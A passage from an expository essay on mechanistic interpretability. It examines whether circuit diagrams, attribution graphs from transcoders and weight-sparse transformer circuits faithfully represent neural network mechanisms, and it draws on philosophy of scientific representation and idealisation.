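If every team chooses its own ablation, nobody can compare the results. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, set out a common benchmark, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. It fixes the tasks and models, and for each input it also fixes the altered input that supplies the replacement activations. Its measure of faithfulness is

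f = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(model) − m(nothing)),

where m is the logit difference and "nothing" means the model with every part ablated. A value of 1 means that the circuit matches the model.

Mueller and colleagues noticed that researchers had used faithfulness for two different purposes, so they split it into two scores, each covering circuits of many sizes. The first is the area under the curve of f, which is higher for circuits that do the task better. The second is the area between the curve and 1, which is ideally 0 and increases with any departure from the model. If f were 1.2 at every size, the first score would be 1.2, which is excellent, but the second would be 0.2, which is not ideal.

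The choice between the two scores changes what a missing box means. Leaving out the IOI circuit's negative heads tends to raise f, which helps on the first score. Under that score, a missing box only has to mean that the component does not help the model get the right answer. Under the second, it has to mean that the component makes little difference either way, which is closer to what readers of a diagram will assume.

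*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition based on the benchmark. Three teams entered the circuit track, and two strategies did well. One was to combine several search methods. The other was to discard connections whose estimated effect changed sign between samples of the data, which addresses some of the instability described earlier. For IOI in GPT-2 small, the best entries were 0.02 from the ideal on the second score, compared with 0.03 for the best existing methods and 0.75 for random circuits, so there is almost no room left for improvement on this measure.

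Finding the right arrows is harder. The benchmark includes a model its makers trained to do IOI with a known circuit, so they can check each connection. The best method in the report scored 0.81 on this test, where 1 is perfect and random selection scored 0.44. None of the competition's new entries has a score on it. The two models differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that methods can match outputs almost perfectly and still get a good number of arrows wrong.

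As we saw earlier, the standard score may rank a circuit above an equally large one that reproduces the model's behaviour better. A shared benchmark cannot remove this problem either. On four language-model tasks including IOI, *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* found such reversals in 13 to 24 per cent of pairs, depending on the search method. The researchers then took 100 reversals, from these and some artificial tasks, and restored part of the normal input that the test had replaced. In 96 of them, the better circuit then scored higher. Restoring the omitted inputs to a single component was often enough.

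So an omitted part may supply conditions that the drawn parts need, even if it does none of the computation that the diagram describes. The researchers' results show that two reasonable scores often disagree, but they are weaker evidence about which circuit is closer to the model's mechanism, because the researchers also replaced outside signals when they measured which circuit was better.

Researchers have responded by reporting more scores. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit, evaluates circuits in six ways, including whether the search finds the same circuit on fresh samples. Barez and colleagues propose a framework with five dimensions and say the field's standards are still evolving. As of late 2026, readers still have to check each paper to learn what a missing part or arrow means.

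### A diagram covers only the inputs behind it

Even a well-tested missing arrow is a claim about the inputs in the test. For any other input, the blank means "not examined".

The IOI algorithm discards names that occur twice, so it should have trouble if both names do. Wang and colleagues tested this by inserting a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" just before the one in which John gives something away. The model then preferred the wrong name 23 per cent of the time, up from less than 1 per cent. An extra mention of John did not have this effect. This successful prediction is good evidence that the model relies on detecting duplicates. But the algorithm has no name left to output in this case, and the model was still right most of the time.

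In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) ran the circuit itself on such prompts, with "Mary" appearing once, twice or three times.

| Mentions of "Mary" | Model's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference | Circuit ÷ model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.48 | 3.12 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.29 |
| 3 | 1.23 | 3.17 | 2.59 |

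The circuit did better than the model it was supposed to explain on prompts where the circuit's algorithm should fail. The missing arrows caused this. In the circuit, the second "John" is the only word with a route through the duplicate token heads to the output. The diagram omitted routes from other words because they had made little difference on the original prompts, so the test blocked them. When "Mary" also occurs twice, some of the model's heads divide their attention between the two repeated names. In the circuit, these heads receive a usable signal only from "John", so they always suppress "John", which is the wrong answer, and the circuit gets the right one.

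Restoring ten connections from the second "Mary" brought the ratio down from 1.29 to 0.77. With three mentions of "Mary", restoring twenty connections brought it down from 2.59 to 0.78. The larger circuits use the same 26 heads as the original. Nainani and colleagues conclude that the circuit generalises surprisingly well, which is fair for the diagram's boxes but not for its missing arrows. A reader who took a missing arrow to mean "no influence" would have predicted the wrong behaviour for a sentence only three words longer.

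Name order also matters. When both names occur twice, the model and the enlarged circuit do better if "Mary" comes first. The researchers trace this to one previous token head, which mostly attends to whichever name appeared first. Averaging over both orders hides the difference, so even the enlarged diagram needs a caption specifying which sentences it covers.

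## Diagrams drawn from a substitute model

The boxes in the IOI diagram stand for whole attention heads, and a head may do unrelated work on other sentences. Features are usually easier to describe than heads, but a model does not come with a list of its features. One solution is to train a second network with more readable parts to imitate the original, and draw the diagram from the imitation. Anthropic's attribution graphs, which show how features contributed to one output on one prompt, are the best-known diagrams of this kind. Such a diagram can describe the imitation accurately and still be wrong about the original.

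### How researchers make an attribution graph

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe the method, which extends earlier work in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024). They used it on an 18-layer research model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight commercial model. It has six steps:

1. Train a cross-layer transcoder, a network of up to 30 million features divided among the model's layers. Each feature reads the residual stream at its own layer and adds to the output of the MLP there and in every later layer. Training rewards accurate copies of the MLPs' outputs and penalises having many features active at once.
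2. Put the transcoder in place of the MLPs. The result is the replacement model, which keeps the original attention heads.
3. Adapt the replacement model to one prompt. The researchers record where each attention head attends in the original model and hold these attention patterns fixed, along with the factors that rescale the residual stream. They also add "error nodes", which supply whatever the features get wrong about each MLP's output.
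4. Calculate an arrow from each active node to every later node it affects.
5. Prune the nodes and arrows with the least influence on the output.
6. Group similar features by hand into "supernodes" and label them.

The third step makes the fourth one simple. With the attention patterns fixed and the MLPs replaced, doubling a feature's activation doubles its direct contribution to any later feature. The arrow from a source s to a target t has the value

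A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t),

where a(s) is the activation of the source and w(s→t) is the combined strength of all direct routes from s to t. The arrows into a feature add up to its input, before its activation function.

We can calculate some of these arrows for N, treating its own units as the features. On the input (1,1), the arrow from h1 to y is 2 × 1 = 2 and the arrow from h2 to y is 1 × (−2) = −2, so y is 0. On (1,0), h2 is inactive, so it does not appear in the graph. The only remaining path runs from x1 through h1 to y, and someone who saw only this graph might think that N computes "OR".

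Error nodes make the adapted replacement model reproduce the original's output exactly on the prompt it was adapted to. If an MLP's output should be 1 and the features produce 0.7, the error node supplies 0.3. But the error node would supply the full 1 if the features produced 0, so we can't learn anything about the features from the match in outputs. Error nodes also have no incoming arrows, so we can't trace their contribution back to the prompt.

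Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of arrows. Pruning typically removes about 90 per cent of the nodes and 99.8 per cent of the arrows, while lowering the share of the behaviour that the graph explains by about 20 per cent. The pruned graph can still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows, so the researchers group nodes before drawing a figure. In one example, the model completes an acronym for "National Digital Analytics Group". Three features respond to "digital" in different contexts, but only the word's initial D matters here, so the researchers put all three in one box.

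### Four links between the network and the drawing

The diagram is structurally similar to the original network only if each step between them preserves the relations that the arrows show.

| Link | What has to carry over | Evidence from Ameisen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Original to replacement model | Features affect one another as the original's internal states do | The two agreed on the most likely next token for 50% of test prompts |
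| Replacement model to the version for one prompt | Fixed attention and error nodes hide nothing important | Outputs match, but only because error nodes guarantee it |
| Version for one prompt to pruned graph | The removed routes matter little | About 20% of the explained behaviour is lost |
| Pruned graph to labelled drawing | Grouped features act alike, and labels describe them | Human judgement |

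If every step from the network to the diagram preserves the relations, the diagram does too, but one bad step is enough to make it wrong. If we replaced N with the network that diagram B correctly describes, we could calculate, prune and label without a mistake and still produce a false diagram of N.

The 50 per cent figure is for the research model and its largest transcoder. The test left out tokens that the model predicted wrongly or with at least 80 per cent confidence, so it was harder than a test on ordinary text. On average, this transcoder had 88 active features per token and a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5 per cent. For Haiku's transcoder, the figures were 235 features and 21.7 per cent.

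Ameisen and colleagues also measured how much of the influence on the output came from features and the prompt rather than from error nodes. Their stricter measure, the replacement score, counts only routes from the prompt to the output that avoid error nodes. The completeness score, which is not the completeness measured in the IOI study, is also raised by each node whose inputs are mostly explained. On one example prompt, the replacement score was 0.61 and the completeness score was 0.80. With a separate transcoder for each layer, they were 0.37 and 0.78.

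These scores describe the graph, so the researchers also intervened on the original model. Over 20 prompts, they ablated every feature and compared the effects on later features with the influence the graph predicted. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would mean the predicted order was entirely correct. They also disturbed the original and replacement models in the same way. One layer later, the resulting changes had fairly similar directions (about 0.8, where 1 is identical), but the normalised squared error was already about 0.4. The errors grew over later layers, especially in the size of the changes, so the tests give good support for short routes but much weaker support for long ones.

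The researchers chose not to measure whether the features in the final simplified drawings are enough to produce the behaviour. These drawings often leave out "boring" features that the model needs, such as those that recognise a prompt as a mathematics problem.

### From Dallas to Austin

In the companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered "Austin". A person would probably work this out in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, but a model might have memorised the answer.

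The attribution graph has both routes. "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, and "capital" features activate "say a capital" features. Both "Texas" and "say a capital" promote "Austin", directly and through "say Austin" features. "Dallas" features also have direct positive connections to "Austin" features, which could provide a shortcut.

The researchers tested the graph by inhibiting groups of features in the original model, setting them to negative multiples of their normal values. They had chosen the groups and labels beforehand.

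| Arrow or route | Intervention on Haiku | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Dallas to Texas | Inhibit "Dallas" | "Texas" falls, "say a capital" hardly changes, and the model names other state capitals |
| Capital to "say a capital" | Inhibit "capital" | "Say a capital" falls and "Texas" hardly changes |
| "Say a capital" to the answer | Inhibit "say a capital" | The model gives answers that are not capitals |
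| Texas to the answer | Replace "Texas" features with "California" features | The model answers "Sacramento" |
| Dallas directly to Austin | None that isolates this route | Unknown |

The changes in features are weaker evidence than they look. To inhibit a feature, Lindsey and colleagues fix the attention patterns and set the MLP outputs up to a chosen layer to values calculated in advance. Within those layers, a direct arrow has to produce the predicted effect, because the experiment repeats the linear calculation that produced the arrow. The researchers therefore rely mostly on changes in the model's answer.

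The swap from Texas to California is the best evidence for the two-step route. The researchers found the "California" features on a matching prompt about Oakland, so they did not choose them for their effect on the Dallas prompt. After the swap, the model answered with California's capital, although "Dallas" was still in the prompt. Similar swaps worked for other places, but the researchers had to activate some of the new features more strongly, especially those for places that aren't US states.

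None of this rules out the shortcut, and the researchers themselves conclude that the network uses one alongside two-step reasoning. They could measure the shortcut by inhibiting "Dallas" while holding "Texas" and every other intermediate feature at its normal value.

### When the method fails

Lindsey and colleagues say that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples come from the successes, so they show what the method can reveal but not how often it works. Ameisen and colleagues list seven main limits:

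- The graphs don't explain why attention heads attend where they do.
- Error nodes can dominate a graph. When someone asked for malware in scrambled capital letters, almost all the nodes on the scrambled text were error nodes, and the researchers could not trace why the model refused.
- The graphs show only active features, although the answer may depend on something having kept a feature inactive.
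- Most graphs are too complicated to summarise without losing a lot.
- Features are often more specific than the concept the researchers care about.
- Combining graphs into an account that covers all prompts is difficult, partly because features that are never active together can still have strong connections in the weights.
- The replacement model may use different mechanisms from the original.

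The induction circuit shows how serious the first limit is. After a passage about visiting "Aunt Sally", a model should continue a later "Aunt" with "Sally". An attribution graph shows that the first "Sally" influences the answer, but it omits the circuit's central step, which matches the later "Aunt" to the earlier one. That step is missing because the graph holds it constant, not because it has no influence.

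Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) present *circuit-tracer*, an open-source library for making these graphs in models with up to 14 billion parameters. They report the same problems with attention and error nodes and mention newer work that adds interpretable features for attention.

### A replacement that works differently

The last limit on the list is the most serious for structural similarity, because better pruning or labelling could not fix it. For example, suppose we train a transcoder to imitate N by predicting y from x1 and x2. It could learn N's own two units, or it could learn f1 = ReLU(x1 − x2) and f2 = ReLU(x2 − x1), the units of the network that diagram B correctly describes, and add them.

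Both versions are exactly right on all four inputs. On (1,1), both of N's units are active, while f1 and f2 are both off. The average number of active units is 1 for N and ½ for the imitation. Training that penalises active features will therefore select f1 and f2, even though N does not use them.

The mistake is also hard to find by experiment. If we start from any of the four input pairs and change one value to anything between 0 and 1, the two networks still agree. They differ when both values are intermediate. At (½, ½), for example, N gives 1 and the imitation gives 0.

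Olah found a similar effect in trained transcoders. The original network computes the absolute value of each number in a list, using two units for each position:

y(i) = ReLU(x(i)) + ReLU(−x(i)).

With randomly generated inputs, a transcoder learned almost exactly these units. Olah then made about 5 per cent of the training inputs identical. The repeated input, p, was 1 in the first three positions and 0 everywhere else. The transcoder now learned a feature that recognised p and produced all three 1s at once:

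p × ReLU(λ p·x − b).

Here p·x is the sum of the first three inputs, and λ and b are numbers set by training. The original network has no unit for p. But the sparsity penalty is smaller for one active feature than for three, so it favours memorising this input. Olah found that memorisation depended on the product of how often the input was repeated and how strong the sparsity penalty was.

The memorised feature gives the right output on p, but computes it differently from the original network. Suppose λ is 1, b is 2 and no other feature is active near p. On p, the feature's activation is 3 − 2 = 1, so the first three outputs are correctly 1. If we lower the first input to 0.9, the activation falls to 0.9 and so do all three outputs. In the original network, only the first output would fall. An attribution graph drawn from the transcoder would wrongly show each of the three inputs affecting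 all three outputs.

Olah proposes comparing how the outputs respond to small changes in the inputs, as well as the outputs themselves. The table of these responses is called the Jacobian. Penalising differences between the Jacobians of the original network and the transcoder removed the memorised feature, though some of the remaining features were slightly distorted. Olah presents the work as preliminary and doubts that matching the Jacobians exactly would be desirable in a large model, where many features share the same units. The experiment is convincing evidence that the problem can occur, but we can't infer from it how common the problem is.

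### Transcoders that skip steps

Cross-layer transcoders have a further way to go wrong, because a feature in an early layer can write directly to every later one. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tests this on a small network with weights set by hand. The network computes

(a XOR b) AND (c XOR d).

The original network's first layer computes the two exclusive ors, and its second layer checks whether both are true. The experimenters trained a cross-layer transcoder on all 16 inputs. It reproduced both layers' outputs perfectly, but none of its second-layer features was ever active. Instead, eight first-layer features acted as a lookup table and wrote the final answer directly. A diagram of the transcoder would have a false arrow from the inputs to the answer and no arrow from the exclusive ors to the answer. Cutting the connection between the original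 network's two layers breaks its computation.

The sparsity penalty helps explain the shortcut because it depends on the combined length of everything a feature writes. A feature that writes with strength 1 to two layers has a combined length of √(1² + 1²), or about 1.41. Two features that each write with strength 1 to one layer have a total of 2. So once an early feature is active, letting it write to more layers adds less to the penalty than activating a new feature in a later layer.

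Trained language models show signs of the same bias. In GPT-2 small, the first layer of a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, whereas separate transcoders for each layer had similar numbers across layers. In the two-billion-parameter Gemma 2, the attributions of a cross-layer transcoder came almost entirely from the first two layers. This evidence is indirect because nobody knows the correct circuits in those models.

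One reader objected that unfaithfulness matters only if it leads to wrong predictions on new inputs, and suggested testing the small network on non-binary inputs. The researchers welcomed the test but replied that two different mechanisms could agree on those inputs too. Their reply seems right for structural similarity, because the diagram's arrows are claims about intermediate steps, which can be false even if the outputs always match.

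Ameisen and colleagues had noticed this risk. When Copenhagen appeared in an analogy about countries and capitals, separate transcoders showed a path through seven "Copenhagen" features in successive layers. The cross-layer transcoder collapsed them into features in the first layer. This simplification is useful if the later features only repeat the first one, but "Copenhagen" and "Denmark" features also seemed to reinforce each other along the path, and the shorter diagram omits this interaction.

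### A test on a known mechanism

A circuit that researchers already understand is a better check. In the "greater-than" task, GPT-2 small should complete a sentence like "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a two-digit number above 11. Hanna, Liu and Variengien found in 2023 that certain MLP units suppress years below the starting year and promote years above it.

In *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, Goodfire researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder on GPT-2 small and drew an attribution graph for the 1711 prompt. The transcoder had 589,824 features, of which 79 were active at once on average, and a token accuracy of 59 per cent. The researchers then changed the starting year and measured which answers each influential feature promoted.

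Many features were relevant, but they did not divide up the work as the known units do:

- The feature with the most influence on the answer "18" promoted years above about 12, and especially above 60, largely regardless of the starting year. It would promote 62 even after 1790.
- Another feature contributed only when the starting year was between 6 and 14, and promoted answers between about 10 and 30.
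- A third contributed only when the starting year was 11.
- One influential feature did the opposite of the task, promoting small numbers and suppressing large ones.
- Another promoted even numbers after odd starting years. In ordinary text, it was most active before the second half of contrasts such as "pros and cons".

A feature that promotes every year above 12 looks the same on the 1711 prompt as one that compares the answer with the starting year. The two differ only when the starting year changes, so a label such as "greater than" could fit the graph and still fail on a prompt with a different starting year.

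Goodfire's researchers think the results support the method's ability to find interesting structure with little manual work, which seems fair. The results are mixed evidence of structural similarity. The researchers chose their features from a single prompt, and averaging over several might have produced a cleaner circuit. They also measured each feature's direct effect in isolation, although features may work together.

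### How well labels predict what features do

A graph's structure doesn't show whether its feature labels are correct, so the labels need separate evidence. Researchers usually label a feature by looking at the texts on which it is most active and the tokens it promotes. They may also look at its neighbours in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues sometimes started from automatic labels but generally found human ones more reliable. Hanna and colleagues say how best to evaluate such labels is still an open question.

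The researchers could check addition unusually thoroughly by running all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. This exposed several mistakes in labels based on text examples. One feature responds to adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9. The researchers had first thought it represented any sum ending in 5, because a number ending in 5 usually followed. They expect such errors to be worse for vaguer subjects, such as different kinds of refusal, where nobody can list every case.

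A good label should also predict when a feature will be active on new text. The label "say 'during'" suggests that a feature will be active whenever the model is about to say "during". Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Each relevant feature was active on only some of the prompts, and features were more specific in larger transcoders. In Goodfire's test, the feature that contributed only after 1711 was active before many numbers under 30 in ordinary text, so a label based on that text would have been too broad for the task.

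In *Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting*, Birardi (2025) tried to automate the labelling and grouping of features, which can take an experienced person about two hours per prompt by hand. The program writes variations on the original prompt and records how each feature responds. It then uses fixed rules to sort the features into groups, such as those that respond to a particular concept and those that promote a particular word.

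Birardi tested the program on five prompts in Gemma 2. For the Dallas example, grouping and simplifying the graph reduced its replacement score from 0.72 to 0.57 and its completeness score from 0.90 to 0.83. Features that the program grouped together were more consistent in the kind of token they were most active on (0.425) than features grouped by a standard similarity measure (0.183). But the program's rules use this kind of consistency to form the groups, so some advantage was to be expected. Birardi describes the validation as correlational and leaves interventions for future work. The program can save time in producing a first draft, but Birardi has not shown that its labels are right.

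### Training a model that we can draw directly

Another approach does without a replacement model. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small language models at OpenAI with almost all their weights set to zero. Only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero in the sparsest models. After each training step, the program keeps the largest weights in each table and sets the rest to zero. Each unit then has few connections, and an arrow in the diagram can stand for a single weight, as it does in our drawing of N.

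The researchers trained the models on Python code. For each of 20 simple tasks, they searched for the smallest set of parts that could still perform the task well when every other part was fixed at its average value. These circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as circuits from ordinary, dense models that predict text equally well. Removing a circuit while leaving the rest of the model intact badly damaged performance, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

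One of the published diagrams has 12 nodes and 9 connections. It explains how a model closes a piece of quoted text with the right kind of quotation mark:

1. One unit in the first MLP detects any opening quotation mark. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. A later attention head uses the detector to find the opening mark, then copies the value of the other unit to the end of the text, where it determines the answer.

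The diagram here includes the connection that makes the head attend to the opening mark, whereas an attribution graph would have held the attention pattern fixed.

Another circuit, for a more complex task, determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text and treats a high average as a sign of a nested list. If each opening bracket contributes 1, two brackets among 10 tokens average 0.2, but two among 40 average only 0.05, less than the 0.1 for one bracket among 10. From the diagram, the researchers predicted that the model would fail on long nested lists, and it did. Dense models of similar ability failed on the long lists too. The researchers also caused errors in the original model by putting extra opening brackets in a comment before the list. These results are strong because the researchers tested the complete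 model on new inputs, where a diagram that only fit the original examples could have failed to predict its behavior.

A diagram can still be inaccurate when it is drawn without a replacement model. The researchers chose three circuits because they seemed simple, and spent about a day on each, including time removing leftover parts by hand. The four main components of the quotation circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the diagram shows 9 of them. In the bracket circuit, the components shown have 283 connections, and the omitted components add 1,217. Some units also carry information in the size of their activation, as h1 does in N, so describing them only as "on" or "off" would be too coarse.

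The main obstacle is the computing power required. Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times more than dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. They do not expect anyone to build frontier models this way, and they have had difficulty keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights.

To study existing dense models, researchers have trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate activations between them. In one experiment, they changed the activation of the sparse model's unit for quotation mark type and translated the change to the dense model, which became much more likely to produce a single mark where a double one was correct. A similar experiment on a different task had a smaller effect. But the bridged sparse model is still a substitute for the dense one, so a diagram of it needs the same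 evidence of a matching mechanism as an attribution graph does.

### Work on sparse models in 2026

Follow-up studies have supported the claim that sparse models are easier to read, but have questioned what their circuits show. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) tries to explain each weight separately, instead of starting from a task. Its automated method finds explanations for a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in sparse transformers, far more than in dense ones. This is useful evidence about a diagram's arrows, since a weight that helps with one task may do something else in another.

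*Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* replicates the main results of Gao and colleagues but presents evidence that the extracted circuits do not reflect the models' true computations. A circuit can be unfaithful in this way even if every arrow stands for a real weight. For example, the circuit {h1, h2} in M has only real connections but leaves out M's second mechanism for exclusive or. Gao and colleagues say that holding the other parts at their averages is an imperfect test and that full confidence requires stricter interventions.

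Having fewer connections may not be enough to make a model understandable. In *Sparse but not Simpler*, Zhang (2026) removed weights from vision transformers after training. The resulting circuits had about 2.5 times fewer connections but were not systematically more interpretable or more faithful. The OpenAI models were sparse during training and could learn to organise their computations accordingly, so the two results do not conflict. Still, Zhang's result suggests that a circuit's labels and mechanism need checking even when the circuit is small.

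*Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) aims to avoid both the substitute and the expensive training by extracting circuits from the weights of existing dense models. If this works, the arrows would come from the model people use, but researchers would still have to test whether the extracted parts work together as the diagram shows.

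## Other standards for a good circuit explanation

Under the tests so far, a good circuit diagram must match the network step by step. Correct arrows aren't enough for a good explanation, since all the labels could still be wrong. Whether the arrows must be correct is more controversial. Some philosophers and researchers judge explanations by other standards, and a diagram with a false step can meet several of them.

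### A false diagram that passes its tests

Take the variant of N in which h2 gets its input from h1 instead of from x1 and x2. Call it L:

- h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)
- h2 = ReLU(h1 − 1)
- y = h1 − 2·h2

Suppose a researcher explains L with diagram A, in which both inputs feed an "OR" box and an "AND" box, and the final box is "OR and not AND". Two of the diagram's six arrows are false, because neither input connects directly to h2. The diagram also omits the arrow from h1 to h2.

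The researcher tests A with interchange interventions. Copying h2 alone from one run into another makes 16 experiments, one for each choice of base and source, and copying h1 and h2 together makes 16 more. With the usual threshold of 0.5, A gives the right output in all 32.

Copying h1 alone would reveal the mistake. If we run L on (0,1) and copy h1 from (1,1), h1 becomes 2, h2 rises to 1 and y is 0. In A, "OR" is already on and "AND" stays off, so the researcher would expect "true". The outputs of A and L disagree in five of the 16 experiments of this kind.

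Diagram D describes L correctly. Its first middle box is "number of inputs on", with an arrow to a second box, "more than one". The final box is "at least one, but not more than one". D gives the right output in all 48 experiments.

With a network this small, the researcher could run the other 16 experiments. In a large model, nobody can run every experiment, so some diagrams will always be like A, with a good record and an undiscovered mistake.

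### Representation as a licence to infer

Suárez, in *An Inferential Conception of Scientific Representation*, denies that similarity or isomorphism is what makes one thing represent another. He summarises five arguments:

- Scientists represent things by many different means, and neither relation is common to all of them.
- Representation has the wrong logical properties. Goodman's complaint that similarity is symmetric belongs here, and so does a point about chains. An engineer's graph represents the Forth Rail Bridge, and the bridge is an emblem of Edinburgh, but the graph does not represent Edinburgh.
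- A representation can be inaccurate, or a person can mistake what it is a representation of. Neither theory can account for such errors.
- Things can represent without being similar or isomorphic to their targets.
- Things can be similar or isomorphic without representing each other.

The argument from error applies to A. Its arrows are isomorphic to the wiring of N, not L, but the researcher drew it to explain L, so it is a false diagram of L. If isomorphism decided what a drawing represents, A would instead be a correct diagram of N.

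Suárez proposes two necessary conditions instead. First, the way people use the source must direct a competent and informed user to the target. Second, the source must allow such a user to draw specific inferences about the target. The second condition excludes arbitrary signs. If two pens stand for ships and a sheet of paper stands for the sea, we can infer that the ships might collide by moving the pens around. We can't draw that inference if the pens stand for the sea and the paper stands for the ships.

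The inferences have to be correct as reasoning, but their conclusions can be false. Suárez imagines a photograph of himself waving a Union Jack at a royal parade, from which a sensible person would wrongly infer that he is British. He calls a representation true if it licenses no inferences to false conclusions, and empirically adequate if it licenses inferences to all the truths about what we can observe or measure.

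A is not true of L, because it implies that changing h1 cannot affect h2. It is also not empirically adequate, as a false explanation in some sciences might be, because h2 is as easy to measure as y.

The inferential account explains well how a bad diagram can still be a diagram of something, but it is less clear that it explains why good diagrams work. Hudson (2024), reviewing Suárez's later book *Inference and Representation*, raises this problem with the book's example of the Lotka–Volterra equations for the numbers of predators and prey. Suárez grants that a correlation could satisfy the equations and still be spurious. Hudson concludes that a successful model must correspond to something in the world, and thinks that admitting this sounds like giving up inferentialism.

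In L, the researcher got 32 predictions right because h1 and h2 are on exactly when "OR" and "AND" are, and because the diagram's two arrows into the final box are correct. The predictions fail at the link between h1 and h2, where the diagram doesn't match the network.

Suárez could accept most of this. He separates what makes something a representation from the means people use to draw inferences from it, and he allows that those means are sometimes isomorphism or similarity. His theory is also not meant to explain what makes a representation accurate. Chakravartty (2009), in *Informational versus functional theories of scientific representation*, describes the conflict between these two kinds of theory as only apparent. That seems right for circuit diagrams, because Suárez's arguments count against using structural similarity to decide what a drawing represents, but not against using it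 to find the drawing's mistakes.

### Can a false step be a harmless simplification?

Love and Nathan (2015), in *The Idealization of Causation in Mechanistic Explanation*, distinguish abstraction, which leaves details out, from idealisation, which deliberately misrepresents them. Our drawings of N omit the bias of h2, which is abstraction. Someone who defends A on the grounds that every useful diagram simplifies would have to count a false arrow as idealisation.

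Biologists idealise causes routinely. In a typical textbook diagram of gene expression, a single oval labelled "transcription factor" attaches to the DNA and switches on a gene. Love and Nathan find three misrepresentations in such diagrams:

1. A complex of several molecules attaches to the site, not a single molecule.
2. No individual complex makes a difference, because complexes keep falling off and others take their place.
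3. What does make a difference is the concentration of the factor relative to that of a repressor, and the diagram omits it. If the gene needs a ratio of 3 to 1, the same drawing fits a ratio of 2 to 1, at which the gene stays off.

Biologists know all this and still use the simple drawings. Love and Nathan argue that this practice conflicts with a standard many philosophers of mechanism accept, that an explanation should show how a mechanism actually works and not just how it might work.

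*Idealized Models, Holistic Distortions, and Universality* quotes one defence of idealised models, from Elgin and Sober. On their account, a causal model is idealised when it describes some causes correctly but falsely assumes that others are absent. The idealisation is harmless if correcting it would not change the predicted effect by much.

The missing arrow in A is harmless if the effect to be explained is L's answer on the four ordinary inputs, because correcting the diagram changes none of those predictions. It is not harmless if the effect is L's answer after somebody overwrites h1. A distortion is therefore harmless only for certain questions, and whoever draws the diagram has to know about the distortion to say which ones. The biologist knows that the oval stands for more than one molecule, but our researcher believes that h2 reads the inputs directly. I would call that a mistake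 rather than an idealisation, even though the diagram would look the same if the researcher had left the arrow out knowingly.

*Idealized Models* and *Models Don't Decompose That Way* discuss the assumption behind this defence, that the accurate parts of a model provide the explanation and the distorted parts don't matter. The second paper argues that many idealisations distort the features that make a difference, and that scientists accept the distorted model as a whole because it lets them apply useful mathematical techniques. Attribution graphs may be an example, since researchers hold the attention patterns fixed to keep the arrows simple to calculate, which doesn't tell us which arrows to believe.

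### When more detail helps

Baumgartner and Casini (2025), in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*, quote Craver's 2007 standard that good explanations describe "all and only" the relevant components, activities, properties and organisational features. The word "only" excludes irrelevant details, but critics often accuse mechanists such as Craver and Kaplan of holding that more detail always makes an explanation better. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*, Craver denies that he is committed to "more details the better". He points out that an ideally complete explanation would often be unwieldy, and that scientists have legitimate practical reasons for leaving things out.

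Craver and Kaplan have since made the standard more precise. A detail improves an explanation only if it is relevant to the phenomenon, and they describe the phenomenon as a contrast: why did this happen rather than that? For L, the contrast decides whether we need the missing arrow:

- Why is y 0 rather than 2 on (1,1)? Because h2 is on and cancels h1. Where h2 gets its input is a further question.
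- Why does copying h1 from (1,1) into a run on (0,1) give "false" rather than "true"? Because h1 switches h2 on. Without the arrow between them, we can't explain it.

Neither answer would improve if we added which processor ran the network. This is a sensible way to decide what to leave out, and it answers the objection that mechanists want a diagram as complicated as the model. But it works only if we know the contrast in advance. People who use a published circuit diagram may ask questions its authors never considered, and they can't tell from the diagram which details the authors judged irrelevant.

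### Predicting and changing behaviour

By a more practical standard, a diagram is good if it helps people predict or change what the model does. Many people want this from interpretability. An engineer who only ever overwrites h2 could rely on A without any disadvantage. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) note that researchers already test features by their usefulness for other tasks, such as making a model unlearn something or building a more robust classifier.

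However, if we apply the standard only to outputs, it allows explanations that hardly anyone would accept. The formula (x1 − x2)² gives the right answer for L on all four inputs. *New Mechanistic Explanation and the Need for Explanatory Constraints* (Franklin-Hall, 2016) calls this kind of model a global model, a single principle that links inputs to outputs. Mechanists reject global models as explanations because such models treat the system as a black box. Someone who holds the practical standard can reject the formula too, but only if the things we want to predict include the effects of interventions on the network's interior.

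A diagram can also make correct predictions for the wrong reason and then fail on new inputs. Suppose L has a third input, x3, which feeds only h1 and was 0 in every test:

h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2 + x3)

We add an arrow from x3 to the first middle box of each diagram, so "OR" in A now means that at least one of the three inputs is on. The table shows what happens when x3 is 1.

| x1, x2, x3 | h1 | h2 | y | Answer of L | Expected from A | Expected from D |
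|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
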